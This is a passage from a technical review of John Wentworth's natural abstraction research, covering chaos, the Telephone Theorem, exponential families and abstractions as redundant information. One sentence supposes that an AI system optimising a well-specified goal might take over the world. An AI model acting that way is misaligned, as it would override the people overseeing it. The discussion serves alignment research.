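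The predictive and causal versions seem to give different answers. Let X be the exact charge in one cell, let f(X) be the bit it stores, and let the neighbourhood contain the adjacent rows. The predictive condition averages over what happens in those rows. Ordinary programs almost never hammer them, so the bit is very nearly a sufficient summary. In the causal version, someone may set anything far away, including the program the computer runs. If that program hammers the adjacent rows, the bit is not a sufficient summary, since two cells that both store a 1 can have different futures if one has less charge and flips first.

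The causal verdict is the useful one for anyone securing a computer. But it means that a memory chip, one of the cleanest abstractions engineers have built, fails the strict definition. Wentworth could exclude some interventions, but someone would have to choose which ones, as with the queries in 2019.

In 2021, Wentworth replied to a commenter who expected an evolutionary algorithm designing circuits in simulation to exploit the cases where V = IR breaks down. He thought that a good theory of abstraction would make such violations straightforward to detect, and that once detected they should be straightforward to handle, though not necessarily easy. Rowhammer suggests that even known violations can be hard to handle. Memory makers know about the leak, yet Loughlin and colleagues report that attackers have got past their defences and that the problem is getting worse in newer chips.

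### Why small summaries should exist

The definition allows a summary to be almost as large as the system. In March 2021 Wentworth gave a physical reason to expect a smaller one: chaos of the kind found on the frictionless billiard table. If "far away" means far in the future, f(X) consists of whatever the dynamics conserve, such as the total energy of the balls.

The rest of the information still exists, but in a form that an observer can't use. If someone flips two coins in secret and reveals only that they match, an observer learns one bit about the pair but nothing about either coin. In a chaotic system, an observer's knowledge similarly ends up being about the relation between the large-scale state and digits too fine to measure, so it is useless for predicting the large-scale state alone.

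Wentworth thought that most dynamical systems conserve some quantities, while chaos wipes out information about everything else. Information can also be lost across space. When two people talk, chaos in the air between them wipes out information about the motions of individual molecules in the speaker's throat, but the larger vibrations that carry the words get through. Limited computing power can have a similar effect. Under standard assumptions, a short random string can generate a much longer one that no efficient program can tell from true randomness. A few unknown bits can therefore hide a great deal of information from any observer with limited computing power, even if the information is still there in principle.

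None of this shows how small the summaries are. Wentworth pointed out that for a system with a mole of variables, a summary with only ten million fewer variables would not help. He thought useful summaries were far smaller in practice, but that only measurement could settle the question.

Chaos also seems to explain some concepts much better than others. One commenter noted that genes can have lasting effects because cells copy them digitally, and that people resist chaos, for instance by locking their doors. Such information may well fit the definition because it persists, but it persists for a different reason. Another commenter brought up a document about an ancient event that left little other evidence. The document's weight and number of letters can measurably affect the future. Even the best historian may be unable to establish its accuracy, so nothing predictable in the future depends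 on whether it is accurate. People still easily understand the concept of an accurate document.

Wentworth agreed that chaos does not produce all human abstractions, but claimed that the more general idea of information relevant far away covers them all. On this account, "accurate" describes how a map corresponds to its territory, so the concept summarises part of a model that contains other models. This is a reasonable direction, but he gave no such model, and it isn't obvious what "far away" would mean in one.

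### The project of April 2021

By the following month, Wentworth was ready to test the hypothesis, or at least to build tools for testing it. He planned to spend at least six months on the project, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also supported *Abstraction 2020*. He divided the hypothesis into three sub-claims, with an experiment for each.

| Sub-claim | Meaning | Proposed experiment |
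|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information relevant far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and see whether a few numbers capture the far-away information |
| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language | Run a simulation of the same kind and see whether people recognise the summaries |
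| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries | Train a predictor or agent in a simulated world with known abstractions, then look for them inside it |

The first obstacle was computational. Finding out what matters far away by brute force means averaging over every noisy variable in between, which is hopeless for a realistic simulation, so Wentworth needed faster algorithms. He also needed a way to check whether a trained system had learned a given abstraction. With both in hand, he could train various systems in various environments, see what they learned, and use the results to work out which theorems to prove. In 2021 he was not sure what the theorems should state. (A first calculation followed within the month, when *Computing Natural Abstractions* found small summaries in a simple simulated network.)

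Wentworth hoped to produce an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find all the learnable abstractions in an environment and present them in a standard, readable form. He would then use it on the real world to check whether the abstractions it found included human concepts.

A commenter asked whether it would count as convergence if many systems made the same predictions and recommended the same actions. Wentworth said no, because the claim is about internal structure. He didn't know exactly which systems the claim covered, but thought the answer had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, broadly defined to include the training of neural networks.

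Another commenter objected that the plan is circular. A summary can predict at most other summaries, not the low-level details of distant things, so a researcher would need to know the other abstractions before testing whether one is useful. The formal condition avoids this problem because it compares whole probability distributions over Y, which doesn't require predicting the details. The objection does apply to the experiments, though, because an experimenter can't measure a whole distribution over billions of variables.

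The possible effects of a working thermometer also caused some unease. John Maxwell, a commenter on the announcement, observed that much of science consists of finding the right abstractions, so a practical algorithm that finds them all would be close to superintelligent AI. Wentworth expected the research to bring only incremental improvements in AI capabilities. He thought that if it succeeded, people could specify "strawberry on a plate" precisely enough that an AI system optimising for it would produce a real strawberry on a real plate. The system still wouldn't be safe, because it might take over the world in the process.

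### Useful or unique

Maxwell's main objection was that Wentworth had combined two hypotheses. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that the world has compact summaries that help with prediction. The stronger unique abstraction hypothesis is that there is one natural set of abstractions for any phenomenon. Maxwell believed the first but doubted the second, because languages, cultures and rival schools of scientists divide up the same world differently. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, and an advanced AI system might similarly have concepts that people lack.

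The difference matters for alignment. If natural abstractions are unique, an AI system that understands the world well will have human concepts because there are no others to have. If they are merely useful, the system may have many concepts, and someone has to find out which, if any, are human. Maxwell was still optimistic, since a system that learned enough abstractions would probably have a manageable list of them that included ours. Maxwell was therefore most enthusiastic about the part of the project that would check whether a system had learned a particular concept.

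Maxwell also doubted that conditional independence would produce small summaries. A system rewarded only for making distant things independent could use a hundred nearly redundant numbers where one would be enough. Asking for the smallest summary deals with outright redundancy, but Maxwell added that extra numbers often help a little. For example, someone who already uses the gas law can predict slightly better by checking for air currents in the box. Size then has to be traded off against accuracy, and the exact condition of 2020 does not determine how many numbers to include.

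In replies to other commenters in the same discussion, Wentworth gave his own account of why concepts vary. People who live on an island near the equator may have no concept of snow, and aliens who take no interest in the Earth's surface may have no concept of trees. So experience and values affect which abstractions a mind uses. But he claimed that the set of available abstractions is roughly discrete, with no natural abstraction arbitrarily close to "tree" but different from it. Someone who points to a concept only approximately would therefore still pick out the right one, as a baby does with "apple".

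One of these commenters had argued that concepts depend on the task. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, as they sail between two others. Western anthropologists took it for an emergency port, and the navigators had great difficulty with European maps. Wentworth could reply, perhaps correctly, that the two groups had picked different concepts from the same set. But nobody has an independent list of what the set contains, so the example would fit almost any view of concepts equally well.

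Another commenter challenged the idea that concepts are discrete, suggesting that they might shift gradually. In the commenter's example, a program has to reproduce a picture of a dog as closely as it can with only a hundred colours. The best palette will shift slightly if the program measures error differently, uses a worse algorithm or is given a picture of the dog from another angle. Wentworth answered with the example of points scattered in six clumps. Different algorithms will draw the clusters slightly differently, and some may find only two or three, but they will not find a continuous range of clusterings between six and one.

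This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim to say that abstractions come in well-separated groups, with small differences inside each group. These differences hardly matter in ordinary conversation, but a powerful system that optimises hard for one version of a concept may reach situations where the versions disagree. The 2020 condition doesn't imply discreteness either. It gives a smallest summary for each choice of neighbourhood, but doesn't determine whether that summary changes gradually or in jumps as the neighbourhood grows.

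## The Telephone Theorem and the exponential-family result

Wentworth's April 2021 project needed a fast way to calculate which information about a system matters far away. He already had a method for linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. He planned to treat more complicated systems as roughly linear within small regions, run experiments on them, and use the results to guide the theory. In his September 2021 progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that this plan "ran straight into a brick wall".

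### Why linear approximation failed

Wentworth had hoped to work out which information a chaotic system loses by measuring how fast nearby trajectories move apart within a small region, a rate called a Lyapunov exponent. But errors can grow at the same rate in a system that loses information and in one that doesn't.

For example, suppose a number doubles at every step, and an observer measures it as 0.3 with an error of at most 0.001. After nine steps the number is about 153.6 and the error is at most 0.512, so the observer still knows it to within a third of a per cent. Now suppose the number also loses its whole part after each doubling, so that 1.2 becomes 0.2. The error grows just as fast, but the number stays between 0 and 1, so after nine steps it could be anywhere in that range.

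Within a small enough region, the two rules look identical because both double any error. The second rule loses information because it keeps bringing the number back into the same range. Wentworth pictured a trajectory that leaves a small box, makes a large loop and returns arbitrarily close to where it started. A linear approximation covers only the inside of the box, so it misses the loop and can't show what information chaos destroys.

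Brute force was still hopeless, since even a hundred noisy variables with two values each have about 10³⁰ combinations to average over. In general this problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class #P. Solving a #P problem means counting the solutions to a puzzle, which is at least as hard as the NP problem of deciding whether the puzzle has any.

Even writing down the answer can take too much space. Wentworth's example was a table of probabilities for the states of patches of wood in one part of a chair, given the states of patches in another part. If each patch has ten possible states, a table for twenty patches has 10²⁰ entries. People think about chairs without storing tables of this size, so he reasoned that a more compact representation must exist. He looked for it in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains gases through the statistics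 of their molecules. Statistical mechanics relies on conserved quantities and on a class of probability distributions called exponential families, and he tried to generalise both.

### Information passed down a line

The work on conserved quantities led to *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually unrecognisable by the end, though the length of the message may survive.

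Physical influences also pass down a line, because things directly affect only what is near them. Information about a toaster's temperature reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. Wentworth represents each layer as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates one part of a causal graph from the rest. Given the state of the blanket, knowing the inside provides no further information about the outside. For example, the contents of a closed box affect the outside only through its walls, or through the state they are in when someone opens it.

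Draw a sequence of blankets, each surrounding the one before, and call them M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it:

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

Reworking a copy can't add information about the original, a fact known as the data processing inequality. The mutual information with M₀ therefore never rises:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

The mutual information can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. If M₀ and M₁ share two bits, for example, at most 200 of the later steps can each lose 0.01 bits or more.

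The remaining step is to work out what has to be true when a layer passes on everything it has. Suppose Mₙ₊₁ contains exactly as much information about M₀ as Mₙ does. Since all of it came through Mₙ, the two layers must give the same probabilities for M₀:

P(M₀ | Mₙ = m) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = m′)

for every pair of values m and m′ that can occur together. Let fₙ(m) be the whole list of probabilities for M₀ given m. Then, with probability 1,

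fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

This is a deterministic constraint, a quantity with exactly the same value whether computed from one layer or the next. It also contains all of the layer's information about M₀, because P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)). Any invertible function of this quantity would work equally well. For example, in an ideal gas with a known number of molecules, the constraint could be either the energy or the temperature.

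Wentworth's proof covers the case where the information about M₀ stops falling. In 2023, outside reviewers wrote out a proof for the case where it keeps falling by ever smaller amounts. In the limit, deterministic constraints carry any information about M₀ that remains.

Wentworth had worked out the part about exact conservation two and a half months before the rest, but dropped it as a dead end because he wanted results about probabilistic systems and it seemed to cover only deterministic relationships. He returned to it after realising, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, that mutual information must level off.

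### An example with two bits

Let M₀ consist of two independent fair bits. Each layer copies the first bit exactly, but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit differs from the original with probability

qₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 2

and it gives 1 − H(qₙ) bits of information about the original, where H(qₙ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability qₙ.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit is wrong | Information from the first bit | Information from the second bit | Total |
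|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 1.53 bits |
| 5 | 34% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 1 bit | 0.01 bits | 1.01 bits |

The total approaches one bit, which is carried by the constraint that neighbouring layers have the same first bit. The second bits of neighbouring layers agree 90% of the time anywhere in the chain, so M₁₀ and M₁₁ share 1.53 bits. But by then almost everything the second bit passes on is noise from earlier steps. A message can survive indefinitely only if neighbouring layers agree on it essentially perfectly.

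The one loophole is that a constraint can be inexact at every step as long as it keeps getting closer to exact. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then throws the original away. They cut two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error in every cut. If a typical error is 1 mm, then after ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, and a typical piece is about 3.2 mm longer or shorter than the original, but the average length of all the pieces is typically within about 1 mm of the original length.

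The average hardly gets worse after that, because the errors in so many new cuts mostly cancel. In the eleventh round it typically moves by about 0.02 mm. After n rounds, the standard deviation of its total error is

σ √(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

where σ is the standard deviation for a single cut, so it never exceeds 1 mm. If the person cut only one new piece per round, the standard deviation would be σ√n, which grows without limit, and all information about the original length would eventually disappear. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that is exact only in the limit is an average of this kind, but he had not proved it.

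### What counts as far away

On AXRP, Filan pointed out that nested blankets can be packed closely or loosely, so the theorem has no units of distance. Wentworth agreed that it describes only what happens in the limit. The blankets also don't have to be spheres, and their shape affects which information survives. Filan imagined a house with one directional antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the heart rates of everyone inside. Which broadcast the blankets pick out would depend on which beam they are drawn along.

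Wentworth accepted this. He compared the region covered by a beam to a gear in a gearbox, because information about how fast the gear is turning is mostly confined to the gear. By then he also had other versions that needed no blankets. In the 2021 version, though, the modeller still has to choose the blankets, much as they had to choose a neighbourhood in 2020.

For any given choice, the constraints don't depend on the observer. Wentworth concluded that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and that each agent's concepts are estimates of parts of it. This would support convergence, but the theorem doesn't determine how a mind divides up what is conserved. If the energy and the number of molecules are both conserved, then so is any combination of the two, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the pair that physicists use.

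The gas example also shows how much the conserved information depends on the source of the noise. If the layers are the exact states of all the molecules at successive moments, and the laws are deterministic and reversible, each state determines the first one, so no information is lost and every detail counts as conserved. Wentworth avoids this by appealing to quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies until the only information left about the initial state is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

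Each layer could instead contain only what the observer's imprecise instruments can measure, but then the layers may not form a Markov chain, because digits too fine to measure now can affect later measurements.

### What the theorem leaves open

Human concepts have to work over finite distances, where a statement about limits can be misleading. Suppose a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step. After a thousand steps it still gives 0.99 bits of information about the original, and after a million steps about 0.01. In the limit it gives none, so the theorem puts it in the same class as a bit with a one-in-ten chance of flipping at each step. Most things that people have words for, such as trees, are probably more like the first bit, in that they last a long time but not forever.

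The cap on the number of lossy steps applies to finite chains, but small losses add up. A chain that loses a thousandth of a bit at each step can lose a whole bit in a thousand steps. So near-perfect conservation from one layer to the next doesn't guarantee that much of the information will remain after many layers.

The theorem also does not limit the number of constraints. If printers copy a book of a million letters without error, every letter is conserved. But the natural abstraction hypothesis requires summaries much smaller than the system. Wentworth had expected small summaries to follow from conservation because physics has so few conserved quantities, but in 2023 he conceded that this was arguably not true in general.

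Wentworth valued the theorem mainly because it seemed to make abstractions easier to compute. Finding a deterministic constraint requires solving an equation, which is often hard but much more manageable than averaging over billions of noisy variables. The functions fₙ would also store an abstraction compactly.

In the proof, fₙ is the list of probabilities for M₀ given Mₙ, but computing those probabilities was the original intractable problem. A researcher who wants a quantity that is easier to compute has to propose one, such as energy, and check whether it is conserved. The equation also has useless solutions, such as constant functions, which are always conserved.

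A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics nearly tautological. The commenter's "uncharitable summary" was that the probabilities for M₀ are all anyone needs to keep from a later layer to predict M₀, and that those probabilities eventually converge. The commenter guessed that Wentworth wanted to replace these probabilities with quantities like the pressure of a gas or the length of a message, and had no idea how to find such quantities in general. This seems a fair account of the proof. The theorem is still useful for ruling out candidates, because information that a system doesn't conserve can't matter arbitrarily far away.

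The same commenter noticed that the proof shows what to keep from a distant layer to predict M₀, whereas an abstraction is supposed to summarize something nearby in a way that predicts distant things. A partial answer is that, in the limit, M₀ is related to the distant layers only through the conserved quantity, so someone using M₀ to predict those layers needs to keep only what it tells them about that quantity. In the two-bit example, they can forget the second bit. But the conserved quantity could depend on every detail of M₀, in which case they could forget nothing.

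### Summaries that stay small

In the two and a half months between the two halves of the Telephone Theorem, Wentworth worked mostly on exponential families. He started from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result from the 1930s about sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to an unknown quantity. The number of heads that the coin player had to remember is one example. For normally distributed measurements, the mean and variance are enough, however many measurements there are.

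Other kinds of data have no short summary. Suppose a lighthouse a known distance offshore flashes in random directions, and detectors record where each flash hits a straight coast. Estimating the lighthouse's position along the coast without losing information requires keeping every recorded location.

The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem identifies the distributions for which a short summary exists. For independent measurements of the same thing, the summary can stay the same size as the data grow only if the distribution has the form

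P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(λ(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, h(x) does not depend on it, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The list g(x) contains a few features of the measurement, and λ(θ) gives each feature a weight. Multiplying the probabilities of independent measurements adds their exponents, so summing each feature across the measurements gives a sufficient summary. For a coin flip, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and its sum is the number of heads. The weight for the heads-heavy coin is ln 9, or about 2.2, because heads is nine times as likely as tails.

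The theorem requires that the range of possible measurements not depend on θ. If someone draws raffle tickets to estimate how many a shop has printed, for example, the highest number drawn is a sufficient summary even though the distribution is not of the exponential-family form. The summary must also vary smoothly with the data, because otherwise two numbers could be encoded as one by interleaving their digits.

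Distributions of this form make up the exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions. They are also the maximum entropy distributions, meaning those that are as uncertain as possible given the expected values of certain features. For example, the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics is as uncertain as possible for a given average energy. Wentworth told AXRP he was puzzled about why the constraints are always on expected values, when many other kinds are imaginable. He thought the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem drew attention to this question without answering it.

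According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, distant parts of the world are independent given small summaries. The theorem links small summaries to exponential families, so the distributions that describe distant parts of the world may be exponential families. If so, a mind or a program could store a few features and weights instead of an enormous table of probabilities.

However, the original theorem covers only repeated, independent measurements of one thing, which does not describe the parts of a chair. Wentworth therefore extended it to causal graphs in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. In this version, some variables may not follow the exponential form, but if the summary has D numbers and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. For a network wired like a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6. A summary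 of ten numbers then allows fewer than 360 exceptions, a tiny share of a network with a million variables. But if one variable interacts directly with most of the others, nearly all of them could be exceptions.

This generalisation assumes that a small summary exists, so it can't show that the world has small summaries. It is also about estimating an unknown θ from data, whereas an abstraction connects one part of a system to another. In September 2021 Wentworth saw more than one way to match the two and wasn't sure which was right.

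*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a later post by another author, argues that the original theorem assumes too much independence and that small summaries are possible without exponential families. In its thought experiment, a sheet of carbon one atom thick contains two isotopes. Its area and mass determine the proportion of each isotope, but several distributions of the isotopes within the cells of the lattice fit those measurements. The number of carbon-12 atoms is a sufficient summary for all of these distributions, but only the exponential-family model treats the atoms as independent.

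The argument is less damaging to Wentworth's version, which doesn't require independence. But it suggests that a small summary alone is a poor reason to expect an exponential family. Wentworth's theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that each variable has few direct neighbours.

### The form conjectured in 2021

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* combines the two lines of work. Wentworth guessed that the features in the exponential family should be the conserved quantities from the Telephone Theorem, as they are in statistical mechanics. Let X_L be the detailed, low-level state of a system, and let X_H be its high-level summary. The conjecture was that, apart from a fairly small number of exceptions,

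P(X_L | X_H) = P(X_L | X_H = x\*) · exp(λ(X_H) · Σᵢ fᵢ(X_L)) / Z(X_H)

The reference value x\* is a fixed setting of the summary, chosen so that distant parts of the system are independent. All long-range dependence then comes from the exponential term. Each fᵢ depends on only a small local part of the system, and the constraint between a given pair of blankets is a sum of some of the fᵢ.

A long row of flips of the coin from the drawer fits this form. X_L is the sequence of heads and tails, X_H is the coin's bias, and the reference value is a fair coin, under which the flips are independent and every sequence is equally likely. Each fᵢ is 1 if flip i is heads and 0 if it is tails. For the heads-heavy coin, the exponential term multiplies the probability of a sequence by nine for every head, before Z rescales the total. In a very long row, the proportion of heads in the first half matches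 the proportion in the second half. This constraint holds only in the limit and, like the one for the strings, relates averages.

Researchers already understood coins and gases, and the aim was to extend that understanding to arbitrary systems. Wentworth had rough arguments for the general form, which needed extra assumptions, but no proof. He still had to find out what the features are, settle the exceptions and design an efficient algorithm. Even so, he felt "very close" to the project's first big milestone, a program that would take a detailed simulation and return its natural abstractions.

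### What happened to the two results

Wentworth continued with exponential families in 2022. In May he gave an argument based on how an observer's probabilities change along the chain of blankets. The probabilities for M₀ at one layer are a weighted average of those at the layer before:

P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) = Σ P(M₀ | Mₙ) · P(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

where the sum is over the possible values of Mₙ. On average, mixing probabilities in this way can only raise their entropy or leave it unchanged. It is also a linear operation, so Wentworth reasoned that the quantities it conserves should be expected values. The observer should therefore end up as uncertain as those expected values allow, which is the definition of an exponential family. In the example with two bits, the observer stays certain about the first bit and drifts towards 50–50 on the second.

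This would also explain why the constraints are always on expected values. Wentworth called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer in small systems. The argument also followed information along only one direction, so it couldn't show that the features are sums of local terms, which the conjecture required.

In a second argument, he applied his generalised theorem to redundant information, and later in 2022 he reported having a proof. By March 2023 he had told outside reviewers that the proof was wrong and that the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false.

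The Telephone Theorem lasted better. In May 2023 Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* that it had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and he proposed a better one. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists it among the pieces that he and Lorell consider settled "to varying extents". It states the theorem as the claim that information which travels a nontrivial distance must be approximately conserved. This version is closer than the 2021 one to what a theory of everyday concepts needs, but the limit argument doesn't establish it with usable error bounds. The theorems about natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell published in 2025 explicitly allow for approximation error.

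The same list contains no general result about exponential families. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still uses one exponential family, the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, but only as the best available prediction for a gas. It lists as an open problem how to sample a system's detailed state efficiently from its high-level summary. Even after accounting for every long-range influence, Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to sample a small neighbourhood, because they would first need a realistic sample of its boundary. The form conjectured in 2021 would have given a formula for the distribution they want to sample.

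## Abstractions as redundant information

In February 2022, Wentworth redefined abstractions from information that reaches distant places to information stored in many places. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) uses the example of a pencil. Someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core inside wood could learn it from any of many pencils, then predict what is inside the rest. Similarly, a patch of a spinning gear's surface a few nanometres wide holds a hundred or so atoms, and averaging their motion around the gear's centre gives a reasonably precise estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. Distant patches don't provide a similar estimate of a single atom's vibration.

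Under the Telephone Theorem, only conserved information travels indefinitely. Wentworth noticed that the same information must therefore be present in every layer it passes through. He then worked out a mathematical test for that kind of repetition, and only afterwards saw the intuition behind treating abstractions as redundant information.

### The resampling test

One can test for redundant information by removing part of a system and checking what can be recovered from the rest. Suppose a geneticist has the genomes of many people and loses one. At most positions the remaining genomes are identical, so the geneticist can fill in the missing one there. Where 10% of them carry a mutation, the geneticist can only guess at random, including the mutation about 10% of the time. The reconstructed genome therefore keeps what the genomes have in common, while the rest is random.

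Wentworth's procedure repeats this step:

1. Start with variables X₁, …, Xₙ, their joint probability distribution, and an actual value for each. Call this starting state X⁰.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Do this for a very long time, and call the final state X^∞.
4. See what the final state still reveals about the starting state.

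Outside reviewers, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), wrote the amount of redundant information as I(X⁰; X^∞). A function F contains all of it if

P(X^∞ | X⁰) = P(X^∞ | F(X⁰))

Statisticians call the procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting state that persists for many steps, which statisticians want to get rid of quickly.

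### Flipping a coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin N times, and every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The variables are the flips, and the bias itself is not one of them. If the other N − 1 flips include k heads, a redrawn flip lands heads with probability

(k + 1) / (N + 1)

For example, if 70 out of 100 flips are heads and the procedure redraws one of the tails, the new flip is heads with probability 71/101, or about 70%. The other flips record the bias, so the proportion of heads tends to stay about the same.

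The record is slightly imperfect because the formula shifts the probability of heads slightly towards one half. On average, each redraw multiplies the gap between the number of heads and N/2 by 1 − 2/(N(N + 1)).

| Number of flips | Redraws before the expected gap halves | Redraws per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 4 |
| 100 | 3,500 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 347,000 | 347 |
| 1,000,000 | 347 billion | 347,000 |

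The order of the heads and tails disappears much sooner. After ten million redraws of a million flips, only about 45 flips will not have been redrawn, so almost nothing remains of the original sequence. But if 70% of the flips were heads at the start, the proportion will typically still be within about 0.2 percentage points of 70%. The procedure has separated the coin's bias from the details of the individual flips, although nobody specified that there was a coin.

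With finitely many flips, however, information about the initial proportion of heads is eventually lost too. Every sequence of heads and tails has nonzero probability, so the process can get from any sequence to any other, and after enough redraws its distribution no longer depends on where it began. I(X⁰; X^∞) is therefore zero, even with a million flips.

The information can be lost extremely slowly. Suppose a coin from the drawer, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, is flipped a hundred times. To get from mostly heads to mostly tails one flip at a time, the process has to pass through a sequence with exactly 50 of each, and such sequences have a total probability of about 5 in 10²⁴. Even a billion redraws would have less than one chance in a hundred trillion of reaching one. For practical purposes the hundred flips retain the information about which coin they came from, but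 by the definition they contain no redundant information.

As in the Telephone Theorem, information survives forever in a finite system only if different parts of the system contain perfect copies of it. Wentworth's example is a coin flip and an accurate written record of it, each of which can be restored from the other indefinitely.

Wentworth therefore applied the definition to infinitely large systems, which can conserve information that finite systems lose slowly. The result can then depend on the order in which quantities go to infinity. In another of his examples, someone measures a stick N times with a typical error of σ, and the average measurement drifts by about σ√(2T/N) over T rounds of resampling. The process conserves the length if N goes to infinity first, because the drift vanishes, but loses it if T does. Wentworth handled these subtleties "mainly by ignoring them", in the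 hope that a mathematician would tidy up later. He added that what matters in practice is information that takes a long time to lose. That is sensible, but the definition then needs a threshold for how long is long enough, which he did not give.

### What redundancy gained

The main improvement was that one summary now served for every notion of distance. Under the Telephone Theorem, the surviving information depends on how someone draws the nested Markov blankets, as in Filan's house with two directional antennas. Resampling doesn't involve any blankets. It gives a single function F, and Wentworth claimed that for every infinite sequence of non-overlapping nested blankets B₁, B₂, …,

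I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n grows

In other words, distant parts of the system are independent given the redundant information.

He argues that information that travels indefinitely must be computable from each layer separately. When the procedure redraws a variable in one layer, the neighbouring layers still contain that information, so the new value must agree with it. Information that travels far therefore also survives resampling. In the gear, the rotation speed can be computed from any ring of metal, and if resampling conserves only that speed, the rattling of one chunk is independent of the rattling of a distant one.

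The redundancy definition also applies to concepts for which distance has no clear meaning. A commenter pointed out that "it is night-time" and "illegal" are useful parts of a world model but don't really have coordinates. Night-time is easy to describe as redundant information because the sky, the street lamps and the clocks all indicate it. Wentworth also expected the new definition to help with grouping objects into kinds, such as pencils, regardless of how far apart they are.

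But the modeller still has to decide what the variables are. Another commenter observed that in the pencil example each variable is already a whole pencil, so someone has divided the world into objects before the procedure starts. The same commenter noted that a gear's resampled values come from an observer's probabilities rather than a physical process, so the abstractions might depend on the observer too. This worry seems less serious for the gear than for concepts in general, because any realistic observer is uncertain about the gear's atoms in much the same way. The commenter also saw no attempt to show that F is small in any realistic system.

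### A gap in the proof

Wentworth was aiming for "physics-level rigor" and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors. His formal argument has two steps. First, if each variable in a system interacts directly with only a few neighbours, this should still be true after fixing the conserved information. Second, the reasoning of the Telephone Theorem then applies again, with that information already accounted for.

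The reviewers report that Wentworth later considered the proof of the first step incorrect. The proof relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which normally requires every combination of values to be possible, but conserved quantities exist because some combinations are impossible.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Six people sit round a table, each wearing red, green or blue, with no two neighbours in the same colour. All such arrangements are equally likely. Suppose persons 1 and 4 both wear red. Then persons 2 and 3 wear green and blue in some order, as do persons 5 and 6, and the two orders are independent.

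Suppose the colours are now redrawn one person at a time. If they run red, green, blue, red, green, blue, nobody can change, because each person's neighbours are wearing the other two colours. The process can never enter or leave such a pattern, so whether the table started in one is conserved information. Someone who knows that it did not, and sees person 2 in green and person 3 in blue, can deduce that person 5 is in blue and person 6 in green. Fixing the conserved information has made two sides of the table dependent that were independent before.

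This means the published argument fails to establish the claim about distant blankets, though it doesn't refute the claim, which concerns infinite systems. The reviewers sketched a weaker claim, that F contains every summary the Telephone Theorem could pick out, but they had not formalised it and weren't sure it could be proved. Even if it is true, F might contain other information, and conditioning on that could make distant parts dependent, as it does at the table.

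### Maximum entropy, second attempt

The same gap undermined Wentworth's better argument for exponential families. He presented it in *Maxent and Abstractions* (May 2022), after his argument from chains of blankets, and used resampling to supply the local terms that the earlier argument lacked.

It starts from what the sampler ends up doing. If F is everything the process conserves, the final state can be any state with the same value of F as the starting one, in proportion to its original probability:

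P(X^∞ = x | X⁰) = P(x) / Z if F(x) = F(X⁰), and 0 otherwise

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Wentworth then assumed that this distribution has the same local structure as the original system and that F is small. Under those conditions his generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem gives essentially the exponential form he had conjectured in 2021, again with some exceptions. The weights must make the expected total of the local features equal to their total in the starting state.

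The formula fixes the conserved quantity exactly, while the exponential form usually fixes it only on average. In a large system the difference can be very small. If exactly 900,000 of a million flips are heads, in random order, the chance that the first two are both heads is 0.8099999, compared with 0.81 for independent flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Physicists rely on the same approximation when they treat a gas with a fixed energy as if only its average energy were fixed.

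The assumption about local structure is the first step of the faulty proof, so this argument failed too.

Wentworth also identified a problem with resampling. He expected redundant information and information at a distance to match in the limit of infinite distance and perfect conservation, but it isn't clear that they match when either condition holds only approximately. He considered both useful, since a planner can ignore information that vanishes at a distance, and knowing what a sampler conserves makes sampling much faster. But he had no efficient way to compute both in a large system and compare them.

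### Minimal latents

In December 2022, Wentworth started from the mind instead of the world. He imagined a Bayesian learner that has seen many trees and can predict them well, but is free to choose which latent variables to use in its model. He asked whether one choice stands out that different learners could all settle on.

A latent variable Λ explains what the trees X₁, …, Xₙ have in common if they are independent given Λ:

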